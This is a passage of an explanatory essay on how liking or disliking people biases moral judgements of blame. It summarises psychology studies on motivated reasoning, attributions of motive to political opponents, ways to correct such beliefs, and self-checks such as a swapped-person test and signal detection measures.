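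The same pattern appeared in the footbridge case. People who thought it was wrong to push the man also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more.

An innocent explanation is that people may oppose the death penalty *because* they think it fails to prevent crime, and may be unable to set its effects aside when a survey asks them to. To test whether moral views can change factual ones, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing either that the death penalty was inherently right or that it was inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other practical consideration. Even so, people who read that it was wrong came to think that it prevented less crime and killed more innocent people, and those who read the other essay moved the opposite way.

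This experiment provides better evidence than the survey, because the essays changed the moral view first and contained no information that could justify the new factual beliefs. However, participants answered the same questions before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

In the case of the missing name, coherence would affect our estimate of the harm. Once we have decided that the presenter is a thief, we easily believe that the co-author lost a promotion because of the missing name. If we have decided to forgive the presenter, we may recall that everyone on the board knew who wrote the plan. We may even start to blame the co-author for not coming to the meeting, as people often blame victims to keep believing that the world is just. Our verdict then seems better supported than it is, because it has partly shaped the estimate of harm that we cite as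 a reason for it.

### Motive or prior belief?

The results of the Iraq experiment have another possible explanation. A student who supported the war could have judged both attacks by the same principle, that civilian deaths are acceptable when an attack does enough good. She might then accept the American attack because she thought it would help to bring peace, and reject the insurgents' attack because she thought it would prolong the fighting.

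Kunda describes how critics raised this objection in the 1970s, arguing that in every supposed case of wishful reasoning, people could be relying on what they already believed. As the cash box example showed, two people with different priors should reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues explain that the problem has lasted because people usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so their wishes and their prior beliefs would lead them to the same answers.

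Randomly assigning participants to different versions doesn't solve this. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common experimental designs. One varies a study's result, as in the death penalty experiment, and the other varies the party that backs a proposal, as in the welfare experiment. We can attribute a difference in ratings to readers' wishes only if we assume that changing the result or the party changed nothing else that matters. But either change can also give readers a reason to trust the material more or less, as the dispute over partisan bias showed.

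A better design measures what people believe separately from what they want. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study of that policy. Some knew the study's result and others did not. The ratings from those who did not know it showed how good the methods looked without a result to like or dislike. Both prior beliefs and wishes affected the ratings.

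Measuring beliefs and wishes separately doesn't fully distinguish their effects, because supporting a policy may lead people to believe it works. Ideally, researchers would assign the wish at random. Suppose Priya and Tom both think there is a 30% chance that the presenter left out the name on purpose. A coin toss then decides that Tom but not Priya will receive a bonus if the presenter is found guilty. Both now read the same ambiguous email. If, across many such pairs, the people with a bonus at stake consistently find the email more incriminating, prior beliefs can't be the reason, because the coin toss makes the two groups' prior beliefs the same on average.

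The last experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues came close to this. They had 92 students unscramble sentences before reading about Iraq. For half the students, some of the sentences contained patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal", while the rest saw words such as "diversity" and "equal". The patriotic words made students more accepting of the American attack that killed Iraqi civilians (4.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.59), but did not reliably affect their view of the insurgents' attack.

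This result is harder to explain by prior beliefs, since the words contained no facts about the war. But the patriotic words might have reminded students of beliefs they already held, such as that American forces try to avoid killing civilians. Other researchers have failed to repeat several well-known experiments that used word puzzles in this way, so this experiment can't settle the question.

Prior beliefs explain the lifeboat results less well than those of the other experiments. Whatever the injured man's name, he was going to die and the same people were in the boat, and participants said that his race was irrelevant. Wishes probably do affect moral reasoning, but experiments that don't separate them from prior beliefs are likely to overestimate the effect.

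Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that the cause of these differing interpretations may matter less in practice. If coworkers interpret the same email differently depending on whether they like the presenter, they will struggle to agree on what happened, whether their interpretations come from a wish or a sincere belief.

### Signs of a wanted verdict

A rationalisation can be a good argument, so it is more useful to look at when and how someone came to use it than at how convincing it is. One sign of rationalisation is a standard that nobody mentioned until they knew whose conduct was in question. In an example from Hutmacher and colleagues, people compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Both comparisons are reasonable, but almost anyone looks better when compared with how politicians actually behave.

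In the office, for example, we might first hear that "people leave names off slides all the time" on the day a friend does it. Sometimes a new case does raise a consideration we had missed. If so, we should be willing to apply it to the next person who leaves out a name, even if we dislike them.

However, being willing to apply the standard to everyone afterwards does not fully rule out bias. The liberals who read about Chip first later treated Tyrone the same way, but their principle still seems to have depended on which name they saw first. Similarly, a manager who excuses a friend and later excuses everyone else is consistent, but may still have adopted the lenient rule for the friend's sake.

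Another sign is asking for more or less proof depending on the person. Pizarro describes an experiment in which Ditto gave people a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a disease. The paper was inert and never changed colour. People who believed that no change meant they were healthy dipped it once, while those who believed it meant they were ill kept dipping it. Someone who feels well has some reason to doubt a bad result, but the people with good news did not recheck theirs at all.

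Demanding more proof is not always a bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people think morally risky beliefs require more evidence than morally beneficial ones. But if an accusation is serious enough to need more proof, it needs more proof whoever faces it. If an overheard remark is enough to convince us that a disliked colleague left out the name deliberately, we should not need a saved draft to believe the same of a friend. Asking for an email as well after the draft turns up is a particularly bad sign.

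## Assuming the worst of people we dislike

We accept weaker proof against people we dislike, and we often conclude more from it. When a colleague we dislike leaves a co-author's name off a plan, we may decide they are dishonest before finding out whether the omission was deliberate.

### From a bad act to a bad person

A bad act is some evidence of bad character, so it isn't a mistake in itself to infer bad character from it. How much we should infer depends on how often people of good character do the same thing. Suppose 30% of dishonest colleagues would leave a co-author's name off a joint plan, and 5% of honest ones would, mostly by accident. The omission is then six times as likely from a dishonest colleague as from an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 6).

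Suppose one colleague in ten is dishonest, and dishonest colleagues are six times as likely as honest ones to leave out somebody's name. If someone you hardly know leaves out a name, the odds that they are dishonest rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or a 40% chance, so you should be suspicious but far from sure. A second, independent omission would take you to 80%. Now suppose you dislike a colleague for talking loudly on the phone, and your dislike makes you start at 40%. A single omission then takes you to 80%, so your dislike has counted for as much as an extra omission. This is why we are quicker to conclude that people we dislike are bad. Starting at 40% would be reasonable if the colleague had left out somebody's name once before.

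The reasoning can also become circular. An omission is much stronger evidence of dishonesty if it was deliberate, but we usually can't tell, so we guess from our opinion of the person. "He's dishonest, so he must have meant it" can be a fair guess. But if we then treat the deliberate omission as new evidence of his dishonesty, we count the same omission twice, and our 80% becomes 96%.

### How dislike adds to blame

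The best-known account of how dislike leads to blame is the *culpable control model*, from Alicke's *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000). In this model, people who judge a harmful event consider how much control the person they are judging had over it. They ask whether the person acted freely, caused the harm, and wanted and foresaw the result. These are sensible questions, but people also immediately react emotionally to the event and everyone involved. They may be reacting to relevant evidence, such as a cruel motive, or to something irrelevant, such as the person's race or social charm. If the reaction is negative, they want to blame the person and review the evidence in a way that supports doing so, which Alicke calls *blame validation*.

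According to the model, dislike can affect the review in several ways. We may lower the standard of proof and accept a rumour that the presenter left out the name on purpose. We may keep the standard but see more intention in the same evidence, so that a hurried slide looks calculated. Or we may search the presenter's old slides for other missing names, which we would not do to a friend.

Alicke cites an experiment by Kassin and Garfield in which people read the transcript of a murder trial. Those who also watched a video of the crime scene set a lower standard for conviction than those who watched a different murder scene or no video.

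Other experiments suggest that people see more causation when they disapprove. In the study of the speeding driver, *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), participants more often named the driver as the main cause of the accident when he had cocaine to hide than when he had a gift to hide. In a later experiment, a homeowner shot a man he took for a burglar. The victim was either a violent criminal or the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, who had come to collect some clothes. Participants thought the homeowner's bad mood and the two beers he had drunk contributed more to the shooting when the victim was the boyfriend.

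In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) argues that these people are drawing reasonable conclusions from the evidence rather than twisting it. The cocaine is some evidence of how recklessly the man drives, and a father could perhaps have known that his daughter's boyfriend might be in the house.

Guglielmo also argues that if people blame first and justify it afterwards, a worse outcome should increase blame even among people who see the same amount of negligence. In four studies of a shooting like the homeowner's, this direct effect was weak (average correlation 0.17) and statistically significant in only one. The indirect effect, in which a worse outcome made the man seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy, was much stronger (0.42).

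These figures show that people rarely blame someone more without also judging them more negligent, but they don't show what causes that judgement. It could be dislike, which in Alicke's model can also change how careless someone seems.

In one study that Guglielmo describes, participants judged a likeable or unlikeable man who had accidentally punched a woman. They blamed him more if he had earlier been rude to a policeman and lied to his boss than if he had been polite and volunteered at a homeless shelter. But lying is a moral fault, and participants were asked how blameworthy he was in general, so they may have been blaming him for the lie as well. The video-call experiments with the actress isolated liking better, but participants rated her character, not whether she had intended or caused harm. It is therefore plausible that dislike alone makes people more likely to think someone intended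 and caused harm, but there is less evidence for this than you would expect from the model's popularity.

### Character and circumstances

Harsh judgements of other people are often attributed to a general habit of explaining our own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. For example, if I snap at someone, I might blame a bad night's sleep, but if you do it, I might decide you are bad-tempered. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1971 that people generally think this way. Psychologists call this the *actor-observer asymmetry*, and textbooks treated it as an established fact for decades.

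Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies, *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, tested whether people attribute other people's behaviour to character more than their own. The average difference was close to zero, with a *d* between −0.02 and 0.10 depending on how he calculated it. People did blame character more for bad events when explaining someone else's behaviour than when explaining their own. For good events the pattern reversed, with people crediting their own character and attributing other people's successes to circumstances.

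So people don't generally overlook other people's circumstances; they use them selectively. We may do the same to a colleague we dislike, by blaming their rudeness on their character and their generosity on the presence of the boss. (Malle's analysis compared how people explain themselves with how they explain others. It did not test the separate claim that people read too much character into behaviour in general.)

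### Love on our side, hate on theirs

Selective explanations become more serious when two groups in conflict each have to explain why the other is fighting. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivated either their own party or the other when the parties clashed. They counted empathy, compassion and kindness towards one's own side as "love", and dislike, indifference and hatred towards the other side as "hate".

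They also surveyed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in person. Participants said whether love of their own side or hatred of the other explained why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza, and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel.

| Who answered | Own side's love | Own side's hate | Other side's love | Other side's hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, about the parties (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
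| Israelis (1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups attributed their own side's part in the conflict more to love than to hate, and the other side's more to hate than to love. This pattern is called *motive attribution asymmetry*. Palestinians attributed their own side's part only very slightly more to love than to hate.

Waytz and colleagues use "bias" here to mean a tendency, not necessarily an error. We can partly check for error by comparing each side's ratings of the other with the other's ratings of itself. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27 and Palestinians rated their own at 3.29, so by the Palestinians' own account the Israelis were not exaggerating it. But Israelis rated Palestinian love at only 2.23, while Palestinians rated it at 3.34. Palestinians made roughly the opposite mistake. They rated Israeli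 love at 2.77, fairly close to the Israelis' own rating of 3.10, but rated Israeli hatred at 3.45, far above the Israelis' own rating of 2.30.

People may flatter their own side, so these self-descriptions may not be accurate either. But the comparison suggests that we can misjudge opponents by overlooking their good motives as well as by inventing bad ones. Waytz and colleagues point out that good motives are easy to overlook because people tend to show affection with their own side and anger in front of their rivals.

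In another survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred tended to be less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) or vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These correlations are weak and don't show that beliefs about hatred made people reject a deal. People who oppose a deal for other reasons may find it convenient to think that the other side is full of hate.

People who feel more threatened tend to judge the other side's motives more harshly. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) found the same asymmetry in two surveys of 635 and 641 Democrats and Republicans. They also measured how threatened people felt, for example by whether they agreed that the other party held too many positions of power. They scored each person's view of a party by subtracting their hate rating from their love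 rating, on a scale from −6 to +6. For every standard deviation of extra threat, the other party's score was 1.17 points lower in the first survey and 0.92 lower in the second. Threat was unrelated to how people rated their own party.

This differs from the usual in-group favouritism, which is mostly extra generosity to insiders. It doesn't show that threat causes harshness, though, because respondents were not randomly assigned to feel threatened. In the second survey, people who felt more threatened at the start still gave the other party lower scores three months later (by 0.53 points). But Hughes and Stewart did not adjust for how harshly those people had rated the party at the start, so a lasting dislike could explain both the feeling of threat and the later ratings.

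### What people think their opponents approve of

People misjudge their opponents' moral views as well as their motives. In one of eight studies reported in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024), 346 Democrats and Republicans judged seven wrongs, including homicide, embezzlement, animal abuse and cheating on a spouse. On average, they condemned 6.60 of the seven. They expected the average member of their own party to condemn 6.62, and the average opponent only 5.28 (*d* = 0.79).

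In the next study, 700 Americans estimated what percentage of each party found such acts acceptable. The average estimate was 23% for the other party and 13% for their own. Both were too high, partly because people tend to overestimate small percentages of any kind, so the 10-point difference is a better measure of how much worse people think of opponents in particular. Even the higher estimate implies that 77% of opponents condemn such acts. Most people greatly overestimated how many opponents accept them, but did not think the other party as a whole does.

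Dislike can't explain all of our exaggerated beliefs about opponents, because people hold exaggerated beliefs about their own side too. According to *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), liberals overestimated how much the typical conservative cares about loyalty, authority and purity (*d* = 0.55), but so did conservatives (0.34) and moderates (0.28).

We sometimes accuse people we dislike of stupidity more than immorality. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (2022) reports that liberals and conservatives disparaged each other's intelligence more than their morality. So even if people are convinced that their opponents mean well, they may still think those opponents are stupid.

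### Hostility as blame

In *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, Alam and Gill (2026) argue that hostility between political parties is a form of blame, by which they mean a hostile attitude towards people one considers immoral. On their account, blame begins when we notice something that seems wrong. We may then blame the person at once, by assuming bad motives, or first think about their intentions and reasons. If a man interrupts a woman, we may blame him because we assume he doesn't respect women. When we learn that he is deaf in one ear and did not hear her, the blame fades.

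We are seldom prompted to reconsider our judgments of political opponents. We see very few of them do anything, and know them mainly from posts, clips and polls. Alam and Gill argue that we therefore blame them mostly for what we think they believe and want. Mistakes about those beliefs then lead directly to blame. For example, about 80% of Republicans agree that racism still exists in America, but Democrats think only half do. About 80% of Democrats agree that most police are good people, but Republicans think only a minority do.

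On this view, people who overestimate how many of their opponents find obvious wrongs acceptable have more to blame those opponents for. If they also attribute their opponents' politics to hatred, they can no longer excuse them for meaning well.

Alam and Gill distinguish two ways of blaming a group. In *collective blame*, people hold the whole group responsible for what a few members did. In *group-directed blame*, they blame the group for something they think is common among its members. The two need different corrections. If you blame Republicans because you think half of them deny that racism exists, a poll can show you that you are wrong. But if you blame all Muslims for an attack by three men, a poll won't help, because you already know that only three men carried it out and your mistake is in how you assign responsibility.

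Alam and Gill offer a framework for interpreting existing research rather than a new experiment, and they accept that some partisan hostility may not be blame. Their account also depends partly on how blame is defined. Malle and other theorists treat it as a judgement, whereas Alam and Gill include the anger that comes with that judgement. Their definition is useful in practice because it draws attention to the possibility of thinking an opponent badly wrong without hating them for it.

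### Correcting beliefs about opponents

#### Paying for accuracy

In their last study, Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans to judge the other party's motives, and told some of them that they could earn a $12 bonus for accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the answers with what members of the other party had said about themselves. Participants who weren't offered the bonus rated their opponents' hate at 5.27 and love at 3.89 on a seven-point scale. Those who were offered it rated love higher than hate, at 4.70 and 4.35. Each rating differed by about half a standard deviation between the two groups.

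However, the bonus rewarded people for predicting how their opponents would describe themselves. Someone could earn it by reasoning that everybody claims to act from love, without believing the claim. Two other results suggest that some people did change their minds. Those offered the bonus were more optimistic that the parties could resolve their disagreements, and less inclined to think their opponents could never change (both *d* = 0.24). But they were not significantly more willing to negotiate. The researchers measured all of this in a single session.

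Puryear and colleagues also offered half of their 700 participants $0.50 for estimates close to the true percentages. Estimates for opponents were about 3 points lower in this group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus was much smaller, but the task was also different. People can work out how opponents would describe their own motives by thinking about it, but they can't work out how many Republicans approve of embezzlement that way if they have never seen the figures.

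#### Learning what an opponent condemns

Puryear and colleagues had more success when they simply gave people the information. They told 202 people about Jeff, whose political views were strongly opposed to theirs. Half also learned that Jeff condemned six plain wrongs, such as child pornography. Those who learned this dehumanised Jeff much less (*d* = 0.80), meaning that they were less likely to rate him as irrational or as lacking self-restraint, like an animal. Yet in a separate survey of 99 people, 80% said that such information would not change their view of someone.

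A larger experiment with 810 people tested whether behaviour changed too. Participants expected to solve puzzles with a partner and could ask for a different partner.

| Partner | Asked to switch | Dehumanisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Political opponent | 16.7% | 3.75 |
| Opponent who condemned plain wrongs | 9.8% | 2.60 |
| Political ally | 5.8% | 2.66 |

Learning that an opponent shared the participant's hobbies also reduced dehumanisation, but by less. In the final experiment, with 326 people, learning that one opponent condemned six wrongs lowered participants' estimate of the share of all opponents who accept such wrongs from 15% to 9%. Learning that the opponent condemned only one wrong did not lower the estimate.

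It is a little odd that this works, since one person's views are weak evidence about tens of millions of others. People who generalise so easily from one decent opponent may also generalise from a vile one. Puryear and colleagues did not test how long the effects last, and they cite research in which similar corrections of political beliefs wore off.

#### Associating opponents with good acts

*Learning to Like the Enemy* (2025) used repeated learning instead of a single fact. In the first experiment, American participants learned to associate moral acts with members of the opposing party and immoral acts with members of their own. They then favoured members of their own party less, both in what they said and on a measure of automatic reactions, and the change was still there two days later. A second experiment replaced the immoral acts with neutral ones and got the same result, so people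 did not need to hear bad things about their own side. In a third, the effect extended to the other party as a whole.

This procedure changes feelings, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The experimenters chose which party the good acts belonged to, and a campaign could use the same method to make a party look better than it deserves. Someone who wants to judge a disliked colleague fairly can adapt the method by looking for good things the colleague has really done, since dislike will have made them easy to miss.

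#### The collective-blame exercise

The longest-lasting result comes from an exercise to reduce collective blame. As Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) recount in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Emile Bruneau and colleagues compared eight videos in 2018 to see which best reduced people's tendency to blame all Muslims for the violence of a few. Some videos showed how varied Muslims are, or introduced Muslims who did not fit the stereotype. The most effective approach made participants reflect on their inconsistency in blaming all Muslims for attacks by a small group but not blaming all white people for violence by a small group of white people. In a 2020 follow-up, Bruneau's team found that this exercise still reduced collective blame up to a year later.

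The same questions work on a smaller scale. Suppose the sales team decides that the accounts department is crooked because one accountant padded an expense claim, although a sales manager did the same last year. We could ask a salesperson how much they are personally to blame for what the manager did. They will probably say "not at all". We could then ask how much the accountant's colleagues are to blame for what the accountant did, and why the answer should be different.

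Perhaps the effect lasts because people reach the conclusion themselves and can apply it to the next case, while a fact about Jeff applies only to him. No experiment has tested this explanation. The exercise depends on a fair comparison. If the other accountants knew about the padded claim and covered it up, they deserve some blame, and it would be wrong to persuade people otherwise.

#### Feelings, beliefs and conduct

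| Correction | What changed | Kind of change | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for accuracy about motives | Opponents seemed less hateful and more loving | Beliefs | Same session |
| Learning that an opponent condemns plain wrongs | Less dehumanisation, lower estimates of approval, fewer requests to switch partner | Feelings, beliefs and conduct | Same session |
| Associating opponents with good acts | Weaker preference for one's own party | Feelings | Two days |
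| The collective-blame exercise | Less blame of a whole group for a few members | Beliefs about responsibility | One year |

The evidence on conduct is the weakest. Keeping a puzzle partner requires almost no sacrifice. When Puryear and colleagues invited participants to sign up for information from an organisation that brings the parties together, the share who signed up rose from 45% to 57%, but the increase was not statistically significant. It became significant only when they combined the result with that of a similar study. None of these experiments tested whether people treat a disliked person more fairly when a job or a reputation is at stake.

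### Charity and its limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for charity in a 2007 essay, *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* He wrote that we are too quick to explain what others do by their fixed character, especially when they have harmed us. But hardly anybody sees themselves as a villain, so an explanation of an enemy's conduct that requires them to think of themselves as wicked is probably wrong. We accept such explanations anyway because, in a political fight, saying anything kind about an opponent feels like betraying our own side.

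Yudkowsky's main example is the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He argues that they attacked America and died for what they believed was right, not because they hated freedom. He does not think this made the attack any less terrible, or that anyone should have hesitated to stop it. He wants us to see our enemies accurately, and argues that understanding what they really think will seldom give us the pleasure of righteous anger and is more likely to make us sad.

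Asking how people see themselves can rule out that they wanted to be evil, but they may still have wanted to hurt somebody. People can see themselves as heroes and still be full of hate if they think the people they hate deserve it. The Palestinians surveyed by Waytz and colleagues attributed their own side's support for rocket fire to hatred almost as much as to love.

Experiments also show that some people do act from hostility. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) had football fans and supporters of political parties play games that separated the wish to help their own side from the wish to leave rivals worse off. Hatred of the other group could be an important motive, depending on how hostile the groups were, whether the conflict was about morality, and whether players had to inflict a loss on their rivals or only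 deny them a benefit. Yudkowsky also allows for rarer cases, such as psychopaths, in which an accurate view of someone's mind is horrifying.

Charity is therefore a good place to start, but it has to give way to evidence. In the example of the missing name, one colleague in ten was dishonest. If you start at a more charitable 5% and the likelihood ratio is still 6, three independent omissions should take you to about 92%. A charitable person who finds a new excuse each time and stays near 5% is making the same mistake as someone who explains away all the evidence against a friend, and that mistake harms the co-authors.

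You can also deal with the harm before you know the motive. If someone's name was left off a plan, for example, it can go back on today, whatever the reason. Waiting for proof of malice may take too long, but you don't need to assume malice to act, and assuming it may wrong someone who simply forgot.

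## Measuring the bias in one's own judgements

The easiest way to check yourself for bias is to ask yourself whether your feelings about someone have affected your verdict, but this tells you less than most people expect. Two other checks work better, one for a single case and one for a long run of similar cases.

### How far looking inward helps

In 2002 Emily Pronin and colleagues gave people short descriptions of common biases, including the halo effect, and asked how strongly they and other people showed each one. The other people were, for example, the average American or, at an airport, fellow travellers. People rated themselves as less biased than others, a pattern now known as the *bias blind spot*.

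Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, also found that people rate themselves as less biased than others. On a scale from 1 to 7, 653 Americans and Canadians rated the average participant's bias at 4.73 and their own at 4.20 (*d* = 0.45). If everyone's answers were accurate, the two averages would match, because both describe the same group of people. The gap was 0.50 points for favouring one's own group and only 0.18 for the halo effect.

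In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) attribute people's tendency to see less bias in themselves than in others to the different evidence they use for each. Suppose you find a man attractive and have to judge how well he speaks. You search your memory for a moment when his looks influenced you, find none, and conclude that they didn't. But people rarely notice a bias as it affects them, so you would probably find no such moment even if his looks had influenced you. You can't search other people's thoughts, so you judge them by what they do.

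Scopelliti and colleagues also built a 14-question scale to measure a person's blind spot about their own bias. Scores were unrelated to intelligence or general decision-making skill, so people who think they are unusually fair are not generally better judges. People with higher scores took less notice of advice and benefited less from training to reduce a different bias.

Part of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask the question. Participants first read that people in general show a bias, and are then asked about the average person. They have good reason to say the average person shows it, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. Mandel and colleagues found some support for this explanation. About 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it, and self-ratings varied more.

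People overlook inconsistencies in their own moral judgements even when they have the actual verdicts in front of them. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* reports that people spot inconsistencies better in others' judgements than in their own. They also spend more time checking others' judgements, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the difference.

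People can underestimate their biases and still know something about them. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect. Participants then reported whether and how each bias had influenced them. The correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

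Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so these reports accounted for between 9% and 20% of the differences in actual influence. Real awareness may be somewhat better, since noise in either measure lowers the correlation. But a correlation shows only that people who report more bias tend to have more, and it would be just as high if everybody reported too little.

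People seem to favour good-looking applicants without realising it. Axt, Nguyen and Nosek, in *The Judgment Bias Task*, asked people to pick applicants for an honour society from their grades, references and interview scores. Each application included a photograph. In one online sample, participants favoured the more attractive applicants (*d* = 0.30). Afterwards, 82% said they had treated attractive and unattractive applicants equally, but this group favoured the attractive ones almost as much as the full sample did (*d* = 0.24).

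A suspicion that you were biased is worth taking seriously, and is much more informative than a feeling that you were fair.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, under conditions meant to help the philosophers resist such effects.

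Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, one in which someone flips the switch and one in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned the push seem to have adjusted their rating of the switch to match. The share who rated the two actions the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

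The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. Participants who were familiar with the problem, claimed expertise in it or had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

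The order was probably not a good reason to answer differently. Reading about the push first might draw attention to something that also matters for the switch, but 77% of the philosophers already knew these problems, so they should have had little left to notice. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' answers.

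These findings show that an irrelevant influence can persist despite expertise and careful thought, although none of them concerned liking or disliking anyone. They also pose a problem for anyone who tests their own fairness by judging two versions of a case.

### The swapped-person test

The *swapped-person test* adapts the standard experiment, which holds the act constant and changes who did it, for one judge and one case.

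1. Write down what the person did, what they knew, what harm followed and what their record is. Leave out the name, and any word such as "stole" or "slipped up" that already contains a verdict.
2. Write down your verdict on the real person. Use numbers, and rate the wrongness of the act, the blame and the right penalty separately, since a bias can affect one and not another.
3. Put the sheet away for a few days. Then replace the person with somebody you feel the opposite way about, keep every other fact, and write down a new verdict.
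4. Compare the two sheets only when both are complete.

Suppose the presenter who left a co-author's name off the plan is your friend. You give your friend 3 out of 10 for blame and suggest a quiet word. A week later, you imagine the colleague who talks loudly on the phone doing the same thing, give him 7, and want a formal complaint. Unless you can find a fact that justifies the four-point difference, you have to change at least one of the verdicts. To help decide which, you can imagine a stranger doing it. If you give the stranger a 4, you have mostly been too hard on the colleague.

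The main weakness of the test is that you remember your first answer. You may repeat it to be consistent, as the philosophers seem to have done, and the test then misses your bias. *Speaking Out of Both Sides of Their Mouths* compared people who judged one version with people who judged both, 410 in all. Liberals and conservatives in both groups favoured the people they sympathised with, but the bias was smaller among those who judged both versions. A long delay between the two judgements helps, and so does judging the disliked person first in some cases.

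The wish to be consistent can also be useful. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people judged morally equivalent cases more consistently when they judged them again. So the swap may reduce even a bias that it measures badly. But the two sheets can agree on a wrong verdict. You may excuse both people if you start with your friend, or condemn both if you start with the colleague.

Swapping the name can also change relevant facts. If your friend has credited co-authors for six years and the colleague has left names off before, a harsher guess about the colleague's intentions may be justified. The sheet should therefore include your friend's record, and the imagined colleague should have the same record, even if you find that hard to believe.

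A subtler problem is that you only imagine the second case, and people tend to judge imagined cases by the rules, as the library experiment showed. In another experiment, Bocian and Wojciszke had 64 students read about decisions such as promoting a less qualified candidate. Half imagined that they were the person affected, and half read about someone called Adam or Tom. Their verdicts depended mainly on whether the decision was fair, and whose interests were at stake made no difference. An imagined swap may likewise leave out the irritation you would feel if the colleague really had done it. It helps to choose a real person and to recall a recent annoyance before you judge.

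Finally, the gap may be noise. When people judged the same dilemmas twice about a week apart, around half of their ratings changed. You can check how much yours vary by judging your friend's case again about a week later. If your friend gets a 3 one week and a 5 the next, a 6 for the colleague is weak evidence of bias.

All but the last of these weaknesses can hide a bias, so a large gap that no fact explains is much stronger evidence of bias than the absence of a gap is of impartiality. You can also ask someone else to read both sheets, since people spot inconsistencies more easily in other people's judgements than in their own.

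### Sensitivity and threshold

Someone who judges many similar cases, such as a member of a grants panel, can measure their own bias using *signal detection theory*, which describes how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. The theory gives separate measures of how well a judge tells deserving people from undeserving ones (*sensitivity*) and how strong a case must be before the judge says yes (the *threshold*, also called the criterion).

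For each group of people, you need two proportions. *H* is the share of deserving people the panel accepts, and *F* is the share of undeserving people it accepts. Then:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0. Three quarters lies below a point 0.67 standard deviations above the middle, so *z*(0.75) is 0.67 and, by symmetry, *z*(0.25) is −0.67. The function NORM.S.INV does the conversion in most spreadsheets.

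Suppose a panel sees 16 deserving and 16 undeserving people from a group its members like, and the same numbers from a group they dislike.

| Group | Deserving accepted | Undeserving accepted | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.99 | −0.18 |
| Disliked | 10 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.99 | +0.18 |

For the liked group, *z*(0.75) is 0.67 and *z*(0.375) is −0.32. Sensitivity is therefore 0.67 + 0.32 = 0.99, and the threshold is −½ × (0.67 − 0.32), or about −0.18. The panel tells deserving people from undeserving ones equally well in both groups, but it accepts a weaker case from people it likes.

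The panel makes 10 mistakes in each group, so counting mistakes would not have revealed the bias. In the liked group, it lets in 6 undeserving people and shuts out 4 deserving ones. In the disliked group, it lets in 4 undeserving people and shuts out 6 deserving ones.

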